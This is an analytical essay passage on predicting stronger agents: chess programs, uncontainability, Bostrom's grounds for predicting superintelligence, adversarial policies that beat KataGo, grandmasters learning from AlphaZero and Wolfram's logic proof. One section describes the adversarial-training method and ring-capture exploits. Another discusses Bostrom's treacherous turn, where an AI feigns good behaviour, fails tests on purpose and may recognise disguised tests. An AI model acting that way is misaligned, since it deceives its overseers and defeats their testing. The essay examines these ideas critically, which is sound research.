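If Deep Blue makes a move to which she gave a 1 per cent chance, she will therefore suspect that it found something she had missed, whereas the same move from RandomBlue is probably a bad one picked by lottery.

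Strictly speaking, her beliefs contradict each other. The chance of a whole game is the product of the chances of its moves, each given the moves before it. If she calculated this for every possible game and added up the chances of the games that Deep Blue wins, she would get its chance of winning. The same calculation would give RandomBlue the same chance.

The contradiction is easier to see in a much smaller game. Suppose the computer has two turns, each with two options, one of which loses immediately. A spectator who gives every option a 50 per cent chance must put the computer's chance of surviving both turns at ½ × ½ = ¼. If she is sure that it will survive, she will notice the conflict and shift her probabilities towards the safe options. She can't do this in chess, because she doesn't know which options are safe and there are far more possible games than anyone could add up.

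A spectator can predict that Deep Blue will win but not which moves it will play only because she cannot compute all the consequences of her beliefs. Her confidence in Deep Blue is based on its record and design, but she forecasts its moves using her own weak chess, and she lacks the computing power to make those forecasts consistent with that confidence.

### Coins, pinballs and thermostats

Yudkowsky (2008), in *Belief in Intelligence*, compares the chess case with a drive to the airport in a strange city. The passenger cannot guess whether her friend will turn left or right at the next junction, but she is confident that they will arrive. She doesn't need to know where they started. Yudkowsky finds it remarkable that anyone can predict the outcome of a process but not its steps.

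Some readers were less impressed. In *[SEQ RERUN] Belief in Intelligence*, a later discussion of the essay, one of them points out that anyone can predict that a long series of fair coin tosses will be about half heads, even though nobody can predict a single toss. Another reader had mentioned a pinball, whose bounces are hard to calculate but which still ends up in the hole.

They are right that unpredictable steps and a predictable result don't prove intelligence, since RandomBlue's defeat is also predictable. But the chances for each coin toss are enough to work out the total, whereas the spectator's chances for each of Deep Blue's moves give her the wrong result unless she also takes into account that it is trying to win. The difference also appears when something gets in the way. The pinball comes to rest somewhere else if somebody covers the hole, while the friend takes another road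 to the same place if the police close one.

A third reader gave the example of a thermostat, which is closer to the example of the driver. A thermostat set to 20°C will keep a room near that temperature, although nobody can say when the heating will come on without knowing the weather and the number of guests. He saw nothing strange in this, because a control system does whatever will bring about the result. That seems correct, and it makes this kind of prediction less mysterious but no less useful. A thermostat is still an easy case, because it can only turn the heating on or off, and an engineer can understand what makes it switch.

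### When the conditions fail

The passenger knows that her friend wants to get her to the airport, that he will drive along streets to do it, and that he is a competent driver who knows the city. Doubt about each of these weakens her prediction in a different way.

Without evidence of a player's skill, an observer can predict what he will attempt, but not whether he will succeed. An unrated stranger at a chess club might be a grandmaster or a beginner, and she can't work out which from knowing that he wants to win.

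An observer who doesn't know an agent's options may be unable to say how well it could do. In *Cognitive uncontainability*, Yudkowsky (2015) uses the title phrase for cases in which an observer cannot hold all of an agent's possibilities in her mind. A strong chess program is uncontainable for a novice on the board, but not in the wider world, where she knows it won't knock over the pieces. She can learn to play noughts and crosses perfectly, and then even a perfect player can only draw with her. A program that is worse than people overall may still surprise them by searching among possibilities they handle badly and finding something nobody expected.

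In the strong form of uncontainability, the agent also knows facts that the observer doesn't. Yudkowsky imagines people in the eleventh century who want to cool a house. They might have understood a plan to run river water over its surfaces, but a drawing of an air conditioner would have meant nothing to them because they lacked the facts that explain why it works. They could still have predicted that richer and more knowledgeable people would find some way to keep cool, but not how cold the room might get. Arbital's *Advanced agent properties* makes the same point about AI, that an observer who doesn't know all the rules cannot easily set a low upper limit on what an agent might achieve.

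There are still limits on what even a much more intelligent agent could do. Yampolskiy quotes a passage from Arbital saying that people know chemistry well enough to believe that no agent, however clever, will turn lead into gold with non-radioactive chemical reagents. He also quotes Michael Nielsen's suggestion to use the laws of physics to rule out some futures. These are negative predictions of the kind Hayek valued, and they are only as reliable as the laws behind them. People in the tenth century would have been equally sure of some limits that people overcame in the twentieth.

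An unknown goal makes prediction harder still, but not impossible. Another Arbital passage in Yampolskiy's paper describes finding a giant alien machine whose purpose nobody knows. An engineer could infer from its metal pipes that the builders needed something hard that kept its shape, and from its superconducting cables that they wanted to carry electricity efficiently. She could conclude that intelligent beings had built the machine for some purpose, and expect it to go on distributing energy, but she could not say what the energy was for. She would also have to recognise the builders' methods. If their cables were as strange to her as the air conditioner was to people in the eleventh century, she might take the machine for an odd rock.

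### Bostrom's three grounds

In *Superintelligence*, Nick Bostrom lists three ways people might predict what a superintelligent agent will want. The first, *design*, applies when its makers succeed in giving it a particular goal, which people can then expect it to pursue. In an earlier comment on Vinge, which Yampolskiy quotes, Bostrom went further and suggested that people could predict much of the future by working out what values the creators of the first superintelligence would have, because it would be powerful enough to arrange the world to suit those values.

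This assumes that the makers can state their values and build them in correctly. Yampolskiy objects that in most real cases people may know the goal only in abstract terms, such as "make the world better". Even a precisely known goal determines only a few features of the result. Someone who knows that Deep Blue will win doesn't know which pieces will be left. That hardly matters in chess, but elsewhere the unpredicted details can matter a great deal, as the anteater farms would have to Conitzer's ants.

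*Inheritance* applies to a machine that is copied from a human brain and might keep that person's motives. People could predict such a machine by Hayek's method, using what they know of themselves. Bostrom warned that the copying, or later improvements, might corrupt the motives, and the method does not help with other machines.

*Convergent instrumental reasons* are reasons for wanting things that would serve almost any goal. Whether an agent wants to prove theorems or make paperclips, it will probably do better if it continues to exist and has more resources. This is the same inference as the one about the pipes and cables, applied to an agent's plans. Bostrom did not think this inference made an agent's behaviour easy to predict, because the agent might find ways of getting resources that people hadn't thought of.

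He did think it gave people reason to fear such an agent, since they are made of useful resources and depend on other resources. Philosophers still dispute this step. Svarc (2025), in *Defending Alignment*, argues that Cappelen and colleagues have not substantiated their claim that extremely powerful AI systems will enter destructive conflict with humanity. In their reply to critics of *AI Survival Stories*, Cappelen and colleagues point out that countries keep the peace partly because each fears the damage the others could do, and that people may be unable to deter a far more powerful AI. But the absence of deterrence doesn't give an AI a reason for conflict. Whether an agent would gain by taking resources from people depends on what it wants and what else is available. Convergent reasons therefore help us predict what an agent would find useful more than whom it would harm to get it.

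### Must a smarter agent be unpredictable?

Yampolskiy offers a proof that people cannot "precisely and consistently" predict which specific actions a smarter-than-human system will take, even if they know its final goals.

1. Suppose a person could accurately predict the decisions of a superintelligence.
2. She could then make the same decisions herself.
3. That would make her as smart as the superintelligence.
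4. But a superintelligence is, by definition, smarter than any person, so the supposition must be false.

This bears on only one of the five standards, *predicting acts*, and it rules out only predicting every act. If Deep Blue is in check and has only one legal move, anyone who knows the rules can predict it. Yampolskiy accepts that statistical predictions can beat chance, and that people can typically predict a system's overall behaviour without knowing the steps. He also distinguishes being unpredictable from being impossible to explain or comprehend. A club player who failed to predict a champion's best moves may be able to check them afterwards, or even learn the ideas behind them, as some grandmasters later did from a machine.

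The third step is weaker than it looks, because perfect prediction doesn't require equal intelligence if there is no time limit. A reader of Arbital's page on Vinge's Principle points out that a person could carry out all of Deep Blue's calculations on paper. Deep Blue examined roughly 200 million positions a second, so a person examining one position a second would need about 1,100 years to work out a move that took it three minutes. Like the clerk with her 30 trillion steps, that person would get the right answer without becoming any cleverer. The argument is much stronger when there is a time limit, as there is for anyone who wants to know what a machine is about to do.

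Someone could also use a second copy of Deep Blue to predict its moves. Given the same position and the same time to think, the copy would probably choose much the same move. Arbital allows for this in its statement of the principle, which is that designers lose the ability to predict the moves "without machine aid".

Yampolskiy's proof doesn't establish his conclusion that unpredictability will always make completely safe AI impossible. People can sometimes prove that every possible act has some property without knowing which act comes next. Deep Blue's programmers could not predict its moves, but they could make sure that it never moved a bishop like a knight, because they controlled which moves it considered. Yampolskiy also cites Rice's theorem, which states that no single method can decide, for every program, whether it will show a particular non-trivial behaviour, but the theorem doesn't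 rule out proving this about one program. His pessimism is easier to defend for a system acting in the open world, where nobody has the equivalent of a list of legal moves.

### Amateurs against superhuman Go programs

In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a grid. A player captures a group of enemy stones by filling every empty point next to it, and wins by controlling more of the board. By 2022 the strongest freely available program, KataGo, was far better than any human. People knew its goal and its legal moves exactly and had overwhelming evidence of its skill, so predicting that it would beat an amateur seemed as safe as any prediction of this kind could be.

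In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained a second program, the adversary, solely to beat KataGo. Go programs of this type normally learn by playing themselves. The adversary instead played a fixed copy of KataGo and learned only from its own moves. While planning, it could run the copy's neural network, the part that suggests moves, on any position, so it didn't need to be a better player than KataGo to anticipate KataGo's replies.

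The first adversary beat a version of KataGo that played without looking ahead. It got KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead under the scoring rules for computers. Training it took 0.13 per cent as much computation as training KataGo. The researchers then stopped KataGo from passing when that could change the outcome, and trained another adversary. This one led KataGo to build a large ring of stones and let the adversary surround it, until the adversary could capture the whole ring in one move.

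The second adversary won all 1,048 games against KataGo without search. It also won 1,007 of 1,052 games when KataGo searched 4,096 positions per move, which the researchers estimate makes KataGo much stronger than the best humans. When KataGo searched ten million positions per move, the adversary won 72 per cent of games. Yet the adversary was so bad at ordinary Go that human amateurs could beat it.

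People could learn the trick too. Kellin Pelrine, one of the researchers and a strong amateur player, used it without a computer's help to win 14 of 15 games against one superhuman program. Nobody would have predicted this from his playing strength, though it doesn't mean that a beginner could do the same.

Elo ratings cannot represent these results. The amateur beats the adversary, the adversary beats KataGo, and KataGo beats the amateur in a normal game, so each would need a higher rating than the player it beats, which is impossible. Judged only by its games with KataGo, an adversary that wins 97 per cent of the time would be rated about 600 points above KataGo.

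From December 2022, KataGo's developer tried to fix the weakness by starting a small share of its training games from positions based on the attack. The retrained program defended well against the original adversary. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, then trained new adversaries against later versions. One exploited a different weakness, in which KataGo gives away two stones for nothing and then cannot recapture because the rules forbid repeating a position. It won 91 per cent of its games against the December 2023 version, at a search setting that was still superhuman. Another adversary captured rings, as the original had, but larger ones. It won 56 per cent of its games against the May 2024 version, even when KataGo searched 65,536 positions per move.

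Tseng and colleagues also tried nine rounds in which attacker and defender took turns to improve. The final defender could beat all the earlier attackers. A new attacker, trained with less than 5 per cent of the defender's computing, won 81 per cent of its games against it, though it did worse when the defender searched more. Their third attempt replaced KataGo's type of neural network with another, but the new program could be beaten with rings too. They suspect self-play is at fault, because a program that only plays opponents of equal strength that choose moves in the same way may never have to learn about rings.

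To a human player, the new rings differ only slightly from the old ones and are about as easy to defend. Amateurs have grasped the concept, since they can apply it to a ring they have never seen, but the programs learned only to stop particular attacks. An observer who knew only KataGo's rating would have missed this weakness, because KataGo had earned the rating against opponents who didn't build the game around rings. A record of skill supports predictions only for opponents and situations reasonably like those in the record, and an opponent looking for a weakness will try to create different situations.

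The defeats also count against a loose reading of Vinge's Principle. Pelrine could not have predicted most of KataGo's moves, but he could predict the mistake that would lose it the game. Arbital calls an agent *efficient* if it never makes a mistake that you can predict, so KataGo was superhuman without being efficient. It took a program trained on a very large number of games to discover the weakness, and people learned to use it only afterwards.

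### Could anything count against the mind's superiority?

An admirer of KataGo who watched it lose a huge ring of stones might have said that such a strong player must have had a reason. *Why AI Doomsayers are like Sceptical Theists and Why it Matters* (Danaher, 2015) finds similar reasoning in the debate about AI and compares it to an argument about God.

Some philosophers argue against God's existence by pointing to suffering that seems to serve no purpose. William Rowe's example is a deer that suffers in a forest fire with nobody there to see it. They infer that such suffering probably is pointless, and that a good and all-powerful God would not have allowed it. *Sceptical theists* reply that God's reasons may be beyond our understanding, so our failure to see a reason is not good evidence that there isn't one.

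Danaher sees the same reasoning in Bostrom's reply to people who want to test an AI in a sealed environment and release it only if it behaves well. An AI with bad aims, Bostrom says, might behave well until it was strong enough to stop pretending, which he calls the *treacherous turn*. It might even fail difficult tests on purpose to hide its abilities. Bostrom therefore refuses to infer that an AI is good because it appears good, much as the theist refuses to infer that an evil is real because it appears so. Both appeal to a mind whose plans are too long or too deep for us to follow.

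Critics of sceptical theism object that if any suffering may serve some hidden good, a walker who finds a bleeding child tied to a tree can't be sure that she ought to help. Danaher thinks Bostrom's idea of the treacherous turn may have a similar problem. If an AI could hide its abilities, nobody in 2015 could be sure that Google's self-driving car or IBM's quiz-playing Watson wasn't already hiding them and waiting to act. Danaher doesn't say whether the idea is absurd and needs revising, or whether it is correct and people should be far more worried than Bostrom is, perhaps enough to stop AI research.

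He is concerned with good behaviour and feigned weakness, but the same reasoning could protect a belief in a player's strength. If every apparent blunder may be a deep move, no move can count as evidence against that belief. The reasoning has some merit, because a champion's queen sacrifice does look like a blunder to a beginner.

The best reply is that calling one mind superior to another is a claim about results. In *Belief in Intelligence*, Yudkowsky admits that he would make the same guesses about Kasparov's next move as about that of a lesser grandmaster, "Mr. G". But his belief that Kasparov is better implies that Kasparov would probably beat Mr. G. If Mr. G won, that would be evidence against the belief, even if nobody watching could identify Kasparov's bad move.

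The Elo formula shows how quickly losses can build up as evidence against the claim that a player is stronger. Ignoring draws, a player rated 400 points above her opponent loses one game in eleven, while a player equal to her opponent loses one in two. Each loss is therefore 5.5 times as likely if the players are equal. Three losses in a row favour equality by 5.5³, or about 166 to 1, even if her moves seemed profound. KataGo's developer evidently thought it lost its rings of stones by mistake rather than for some hidden reason, since he added those positions to its training.

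This reply works because everyone knows what a chess or Go player is trying to do and when the game is over. A pool hustler deliberately loses games for small stakes to win one for large stakes later, and someone who judged him by the early games would be wrong about his skill. But anyone who suspects a hustle can say what he stands to gain and roughly when he will collect. If someone claims that a machine is losing now for an unknown benefit at an unknown time, no result could support or refute the claim.

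The treacherous turn is harder to test because it concerns the machine's goals, not its abilities. An AI that perfectly pretended to be good would behave just like a good one for as long as the pretence lasted. Danaher suggests that doubts of this kind merely restate David Hume's argument that we cannot infer that the sun will rise tomorrow from the fact that it always has. That seems too harsh on Bostrom, because an AI, unlike the sun, could have a reason to behave differently when watched, as a driver does on seeing a police car. A hidden camera would reveal more about how the driver usually drives. Testers could similarly try to disguise their tests and give more weight to the AI's behaviour in them. But a capable enough pretender might recognise those tests too, and then even a very long record of good behaviour would not reveal what it was going to do.

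## Grandmasters learning chess concepts from AlphaZero

A club player who expects to lose to a champion may still hope to learn from the game. If the champion explains an idea and she later uses it against somebody else, she has learned one of the champion's concepts. Learning from a machine is harder, because a chess or Go program usually gives its move without explaining it.

In March 2016 AlphaGo, a Go program from Google DeepMind, beat the champion Lee Sedol. Its move 37 in the second game surprised both Lee and the commentators. AlphaGo had estimated the chance of a human playing that move at 1 in 10,000, according to *Hybrid social learning in human-algorithm cultural transmission*. A year later a stronger version beat Ke Jie, then the world's top player, who said that "not a single human has touched the edge of the truth of Go". *How Artificial Intelligence Can Help Us Understand Human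 Creativity* reports that AlphaGo Zero, which had learned from the rules alone, beat that version 89–11 within months.

Anyone could copy move 37 if the same position occurred again, but it probably never will. To benefit from the move, a player has to see why it was good and recognise other positions where the same idea works.

### How AlphaZero learned

AlphaZero, a later DeepMind program that also plays chess, started with only the rules and learned by playing against itself. Its neural network takes a position and produces a probability for each possible move and an estimate of who will win. A search uses these numbers to look ahead along promising lines, and usually finds a better move than the network would alone. Training then adjusts the network to match the search's choices and the results of the games, so the next search starts from better guesses.

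*Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* reports that many human chess concepts can be read quite accurately from the network's internal activity, even though AlphaZero was trained without human games. This overlap should make teaching easier, but researchers who look only for human concepts will miss the network's other concepts.

In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), Schut, Tomašev and colleagues looked for chess concepts in AlphaZero that humans didn't already know, and tried to teach them to four of the world's best players. A journal version, *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, appeared in 2025.

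### A concept as a direction

Schut and colleagues define a concept as a unit of knowledge that helps with a task and contains nothing irrelevant. For example, someone with the concept of a beak can use it to find beaks on birds.

Each layer of AlphaZero's network turns a chess position into a long list of numbers, called activations. One of the layers the researchers studied produces 16,384 of them. The researchers represent a concept by a second list of the same length, a *concept vector*, which gives each activation a weight. Multiplying each activation by its weight and adding the results gives a total that indicates how strongly the concept is present. Geometrically, the weights define a direction, and the total rises as the activations move in that direction.

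They found the weights as follows.

1. Let AlphaZero search from a position, and save the line of play it prefers and a line it considered but rejected.
2. Record the activations after each move along both lines.
3. Find weights that give the preferred line the higher total at every step. If v stands for the weights and z⁺ and z⁻ for the activations on the preferred and rejected lines, v·z⁺ has to exceed v·z⁻.
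4. Among all the weights that do this, choose those whose sizes add up to the least, which makes most of them zero.
5. Add more rejected lines, including some that branch off a move or two later, to make an accidental fit less likely.

Suppose a layer had only three activations, (2, 5, 1) on the preferred line and (2, 1, 4) on the rejected one. The weights (0, 1, 0) give totals of 5 and 1, so they pass because the preferred line has the higher total. The weights (0, 1, −1) also pass, with totals of 4 and −3, but their absolute values add up to 2 instead of 1, so the procedure selects the first set over the second. If AlphaZero's plan is to prevent something, the preferred line has to have the lower total.

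The method assumes that AlphaZero represents concepts as directions in its activations. Researchers have found many concepts this way in other networks, including language models, but the method will miss any concept that AlphaZero stores differently.

### Choosing concepts to teach

Many of the resulting vectors represented familiar ideas or applied to only one position. To find ideas that AlphaZero had learned late, Schut and colleagues used positions where two versions of it, 75 Elo points apart, disagreed about the best move. They then filtered the concepts in two ways.

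To test whether a concept could be taught, the researchers used an earlier version of AlphaZero as a student. It had to be competent at chess but choose the same move as the final version in fewer than a fifth of the positions that illustrated the concept. They trained it on some of these positions and tested it on others. Students trained this way improved considerably more than students trained on random positions from AlphaZero's games. Fifty passes through a small set of examples taught them as much about the concept as 10,000 to 250,000 rounds of ordinary training. The researchers discarded concepts that failed the test, which removed 97.6 per cent of the candidates.

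To test for novelty, the researchers ran positions from human games and from AlphaZero's games through the network. In the layer with 16,384 activations, the human positions varied in 7,857 independent directions and AlphaZero's in 8,269. The researchers tried to rebuild each concept vector from the main directions in each set, and kept the concept only if AlphaZero's directions gave the closer match no matter how many directions they used. This removed 27.1 per cent of the concepts that had passed the first filter. About 17 of every 1,000 candidates would pass both filters.

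The novelty filter compares concepts with what grandmasters have played, not with everything they know. A player could understand an idea but never get a chance to use it.

### Four players and about a hundred puzzles

All four grandmasters held or had held a world championship title. Each worked on puzzles for a different set of three or four concepts. They first tried to find the best move in four puzzles per concept, then studied the same puzzles alongside AlphaZero's preferred lines, and finally tried new puzzles for the same concepts. Nobody told them what the concepts were or which puzzles belonged together. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

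| Grandmaster | Solved before teaching | Solved after teaching |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| All four | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 51 (47%) |

All four grandmasters improved, though the fourth barely did. Scores rose for eight of the thirteen concepts, stayed the same for three and fell for two. On average the players solved 0.85 more puzzles per concept. Schut and colleagues report a standard error of 0.12 for this gain, which looks too small. Players can only gain or lose whole puzzles, so eight rises, three ties and two falls with this average imply a standard error of at least 0.3. The gain would then be less than three standard errors from zero instead of seven, which is still some evidence that it wasn't luck, but much weaker evidence than the reported figure would give.

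### A queen for a knight and a bishop

In one published puzzle, the grandmaster wanted to put White's bishop on the square e3, a natural move that brings out a piece and helps control the centre. AlphaZero put the bishop on g5 instead, where Black can chase it away by pushing a pawn to h6. The bishop then retreats to e3.

AlphaZero takes an extra move to reach the square the grandmaster had chosen, but Black's pawn is now on h6, which weakens the protection around Black's king. In the line AlphaZero calculated, a few exchanges follow and Black's knight moves to g4. White takes the knight with a pawn, lets Black's bishop take the queen, and then takes that bishop. By the usual count, White has given up a queen worth nine points for a knight and a bishop worth six together. White has no immediate win but keeps bringing out pieces and has the better position.

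Schut and colleagues say that the same sacrifice would lose if the pawn had not moved to h6. Someone who understands the idea should therefore be able to say what would happen with the pawn still on h7, which is the kind of what-if question Woodward's test requires.

Another puzzle for the same concept looks quite different. White makes a quiet queen move and later offers a pawn in front of White's own king, although players normally try to keep the king safe. The grandmaster missed the main idea in both puzzles and solved none of the four puzzles for the concept before studying AlphaZero's lines. After studying them, the grandmaster solved two of four new puzzles.

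The researchers have trouble saying what the two positions have in common. They suggest that the concept uses an opponent's weaknesses to reach long-term goals, often by improving the placement of White's pieces, but warn that this description may be incomplete. They also compared the concept vector with vectors for known ideas and found links to gaining space and recapturing material. The parts are therefore familiar, but AlphaZero seems to combine them at new times, and a grandmaster called one of the ideas "not natural".

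### Did the grandmasters grasp anything?

The final puzzles were new to the grandmasters, so they were not simply copying moves. If they had learned the concepts, they could use them without having names for them. The girl with the tax form, by contrast, knew the term "deductible expense" but could not use the concept.

The grandmasters may instead have learned something more general. After a dozen puzzles in which the natural move was often wrong, a player might start looking for odd, quiet moves and worry less about losing material. That would raise their score even if they hadn't grasped a particular concept. Schut and colleagues acknowledge this possibility, but think it is less likely with players at this level because they already look for unusual ideas. However, the grandmaster who chose the natural bishop move and missed all four puzzles for that concept seems to have been someone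 who could still benefit from being more suspicious of natural moves.

A control group would help to settle this, but the researchers describe none for the grandmasters. In the network experiments, they included student networks that learned from random AlphaZero positions. Similarly, half the grandmasters could have studied positions that illustrated unrelated concepts. Training on one concept also improved the student networks' play in unrelated positions, so some of the grandmasters' improvement could have been equally general.

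The final puzzles also didn't test whether players could tell when a concept does not apply, because it applied in every puzzle. In a real game, that skill matters at least as much as applying the concept correctly. A player who had learned only to sacrifice the queen in positions like the one above would do well in the test but lose games whenever the pawn was still on h7. Adding some puzzles where the tempting sacrifice fails would distinguish this player from one who understood why the sacrifice works.

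Other explanations are harder to judge with so few puzzles. The new puzzles may have been easier by chance, although the researchers assigned puzzles to the two tests at random. A grandmaster can also find a move by calculating what follows from it, without using any concept. The players had already found AlphaZero's move in a quarter of the puzzles before the teaching, whether by calculation, luck or knowing the idea.

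The study is still fairly good evidence that very strong players can learn something useful from AlphaZero's choices, but weaker evidence that they grasped the particular concepts the researchers had found.

### Concepts the method leaves out

The grandmasters saw only concepts that a weaker version of AlphaZero could learn from a few examples, so we can't infer from the study how many of AlphaZero's concepts people are unable to learn. We can't infer this from the figure of 97.6 per cent either, because many of the discarded vectors represented old ideas or fitted only one position.

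A network is also an imperfect stand-in for a human student. The earlier AlphaZero had the same kind of network as its teacher and had already done much of the same training. It might easily learn a concept that no person could, and the filter would keep that concept, which may explain some of the cases where the grandmasters did not improve. It might also fail to learn a concept that a grandmaster would see at once, and the filter would remove it.

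The researchers also looked for one concept behind each plan. This method is poorly suited to finding plans that depend on six ideas at once, which might be the hardest for a human to follow because AlphaZero's search far exceeds human working memory. The players also had limited time. Schut and colleagues suggest letting people play out their own moves against AlphaZero to see what goes wrong, as a pupil would with a human teacher.

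### Go professionals after AlphaGo

Go offers much more data, though not from a designed experiment. *Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty* (Shin, Kim and colleagues, 2023) examined over 5.8 million moves that professionals played between 1950 and 2021. The study used the Go program KataGo to estimate the chance of winning after each human move and after the move KataGo would have made. A move's quality is 100 minus the difference between these two chances in percentage points. If KataGo's move gives a 55 per cent chance of winning and the professional's gives 52 per cent, the professional's move scores 97.

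The quality of Go players' moves changed little for 66 years, then rose sharply after AlphaGo's victory and the release of similar programs in 2017. The researchers also identified the first move in each game that made the sequence of play different from every earlier game in their records. These novel moves began to come earlier, and they improved more than other moves did.

| Type of move | Change in quality after AlphaGo | Gap from other moves before | Gap from other moves after |
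|---|---|---|---|
| Novel | +1.11 points | −0.61 | −0.09 |
| Other | +0.60 points | | |

Before AlphaGo, leaving the known paths usually cost a player something. Afterwards it cost almost nothing.

Shin and colleagues tested whether professionals had achieved this by memorising the machine's openings. About 40 per cent of the human moves matched KataGo's choice, but quality rose similarly among the rest. Quality also rose between moves 21 and 50, although 99 per cent of games had left all recorded sequences by move 21. It rose for replies to an opponent who had just departed from KataGo's preferred line, where a memorised sequence would no longer help. Novel moves still came earlier when the researchers added 600,000 moves from games between programs to the older records, so players were not just repeating whole sequences they had seen a machine play.

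This rules out the simplest kind of memorising, but Go players also learn standard local sequences, called *joseki*, that they can use at different points in a game. A professional could memorise a new corner sequence from a program and play it at move 30, in a whole-board position nobody has seen before. The tests would count this as better judgement. Choosing a corner sequence that suits the rest of the board does take judgement, so both explanations may be partly true.

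Shin and colleagues looked only at the first 60 moves because earlier work suggested that most learning from AI happened in that part of the game. If players had learned the programs' general way of evaluating positions, one might expect them to benefit later in the game too. The study also used KataGo to judge the quality of moves, so a player who had adopted one of KataGo's mistakes would appear to have improved. This probably affects few moves, given KataGo's strength in ordinary play.

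The timing alone doesn't prove that AI caused the improvement, but *Computers and chess masters* describes a natural experiment that supports this explanation. Go players in the Korean Army, who had no access to the new software, did not improve significantly, while players with access did. The review also cites Choi and colleagues, who found that younger players gained considerably more than older ones.

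### New moves in old openings

In *Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI*, Beheim (2025) compared 118,348 human games from 1600 to 2024 and found a smaller change. He focused on the first two moves, which largely determine the type of opening. The mix of openings shifted abruptly around 2018, but within a few years it was changing no faster than before AlphaGo. No new family of openings appeared, whereas players in the 1930s had invented many.

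These results are compatible with Shin and colleagues' findings, because players can keep their first two moves and still depart from tradition at the eighth. Together, both sets of findings suggest that professionals mostly learned to play familiar kinds of position better. *Hybrid social learning* notes that human moves have matched those of programs much more often since 2017, and proposes that people copy machine solutions and pass them on.

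Go players followed authorities long before there were programs. Beheim describes how Go Seigen, one of the strongest players of the twentieth century, criticised a particular eighth move in 1996. The move had been growing in popularity and won a respectable share of games, but professionals soon stopped playing it. Some may have understood his objection and others may have trusted his reputation, but the game records look the same either way, as they do when a professional adopts a move from a program.

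Whatever people have learned, they are still far weaker players than these programs. Beheim gives AlphaGo Zero's rating as 5,185 and says no human has exceeded 3,900. By the Elo formula, a player rated 3,900 could expect about one point from 1,600 games against it. A human can evidently grasp some of a stronger player's concepts and still be far from able to predict its moves or beat it.

### Explanations in English

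The grandmasters had to work out each idea from examples. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) reports that game-playing models can now explain their moves in English, and suggests that this could help people learn faster. A sentence like "the pawn on h6 makes the king vulnerable" might save a student hours of study by showing which detail matters.

A model can give a convincing reason for a move that has little to do with how it chose the move. Describing a concept in ordinary words will also make it sound like ideas people already have, as Schut and colleagues point out. They avoided descriptions partly for this reason, and think a really new concept may need a new word. Teachers could find out whether explanations help by giving one group of players only the moves and another the moves with explanations, then testing both on new positions, including some where the concept fails.

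## Proofs that people can check but not follow

In January 2000, Stephen Wolfram found a single short equation from which the whole of elementary logic follows. Anyone can confirm each step of the proof, but he still can't say why the result is true. Wolfram, in *Who Can Understand the Proof?*, an essay from January 2025, admits that nobody, including himself, has made much headway with it in a quarter of a century. The equation is

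((a·b)·c)·(a·((a·c)·a)) = c

The letters stand for statements that are either true or false, and one can read a·b as "not both a and b", which is false only when a and b are both true.

A reader can easily check that "not both" obeys the equation. If a is false, the second half of the left side is true and the first half is the opposite of c, so the whole comes out as c. If a is true, the second half is the opposite of c, and the whole again comes out as c. When c is true, the second half is false, which makes the whole true. When c is false, both halves are true, which makes the whole false.

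It is hard to show that every other law of logic follows. One such law, a·b = b·a, is obvious for "not both", but the proof has to show that it holds for any operation obeying Wolfram's equation. Some of these operations work with four values, or eight, or infinitely many, so nobody can prove this by trying all the cases.

The computer's proof takes 307 steps, which Wolfram fit into two pages of his 2002 book *A New Kind of Science* by printing them in 4-point type. Each step uses one equation already proved to rewrite part of another. Proving the law a·b = b·a alone takes 104 steps. Without intermediate results, it would take 83,314 applications of the original equation, and near the middle the expression would grow to 63,245 symbols.

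Researchers other than Wolfram have also published a proof of the result. According to one contributor to *A single axiom for Boolean algebra*, a discussion that Burris (2025) started on a forum for users of proof software, Wolfram sent 25 candidate equations to William McCune and Robert Veroff. They published a proof for a similar equation in June 2000, and in 2002 they and four colleagues published one for Wolfram's.

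### Wolfram's attempts to understand the proof

Wolfram uses "understanding" to mean roughly that a person could follow the proof and reproduce it, and with luck feel like saying "aha!" at some point. He first looked at the notation, but naming the most common combinations of symbols would hardly have shortened the proof.

Human proofs usually pass through theorems that other mathematicians know, so he then looked for similar landmarks. He had the computer prove 1,341 small theorems from the equation and found that 49 intermediate results, many of them long, appeared at the start of every proof. Assuming these results cut the proof from 104 steps to 51 but made it no easier to follow. In another case, he shortened a proof from 56 steps to nine by assuming two simple results, but still found the steps remarkably hard to follow.

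He also asked what each intermediate result was about. There are sixteen possible operations on true and false, and Wolfram's equation allows only two, "not both" and "neither". The law a·b = b·a allows eight. He hoped the proof would gradually narrow the possibilities, but the sets of operations allowed by the intermediate results had no obvious relationship to each other.

Language models did not help. When he asked one for a proof, it assumed that (a·b)·c equals a·(b·c), which is false when the dot means "not both". We can infer little from that failure about the models of late 2026, which have produced far harder proofs.

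Wolfram doubts that anyone will ever make the proof intelligible. He suspects that it is computationally irreducible and that the theorem "just happens to be true". He may be right, but his evidence is mainly that his own methods failed. Nobody has shown that every proof of the theorem must be long, and when he tested his program on equations that he knew were two steps from the original, it usually took four steps. He also concedes that mathematicians have tended to find unifying ideas eventually, sometimes after centuries, though he thinks this record is biased because they lose interest in areas where they find none.

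### Why checking is easier than finding

Finding two whole numbers above 1 that multiply to make 8,633 takes most people a while, but anyone can quickly confirm that 89 × 97 works. Wolfram's proof is likewise harder to find than to check. At the second stage, one of the two methods of rewriting could produce 31,431 new equations, and the proof of a·b = b·a uses only 13 of them. Later in the search, the program was tracking over a million candidates. A checker needs to look only at the steps in the finished proof.

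A formal proof checker does this for mathematics in general. The best known is Lean, a programming language in which people or AI systems write proofs as code. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains that a small part of Lean, the kernel, uses basic logical axioms to check the argument for gaps. The author doesn't have to be reliable, because even if a language model submits a thousand wild guesses, the kernel will reject every one that contains a false step.

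Until recently, few mathematicians wrote formal proofs, because spelling out every step was "excruciatingly tedious" (Cook, 2026, *The part of Navier-Stokes no one is talking about*). AI systems can now do much of this work.

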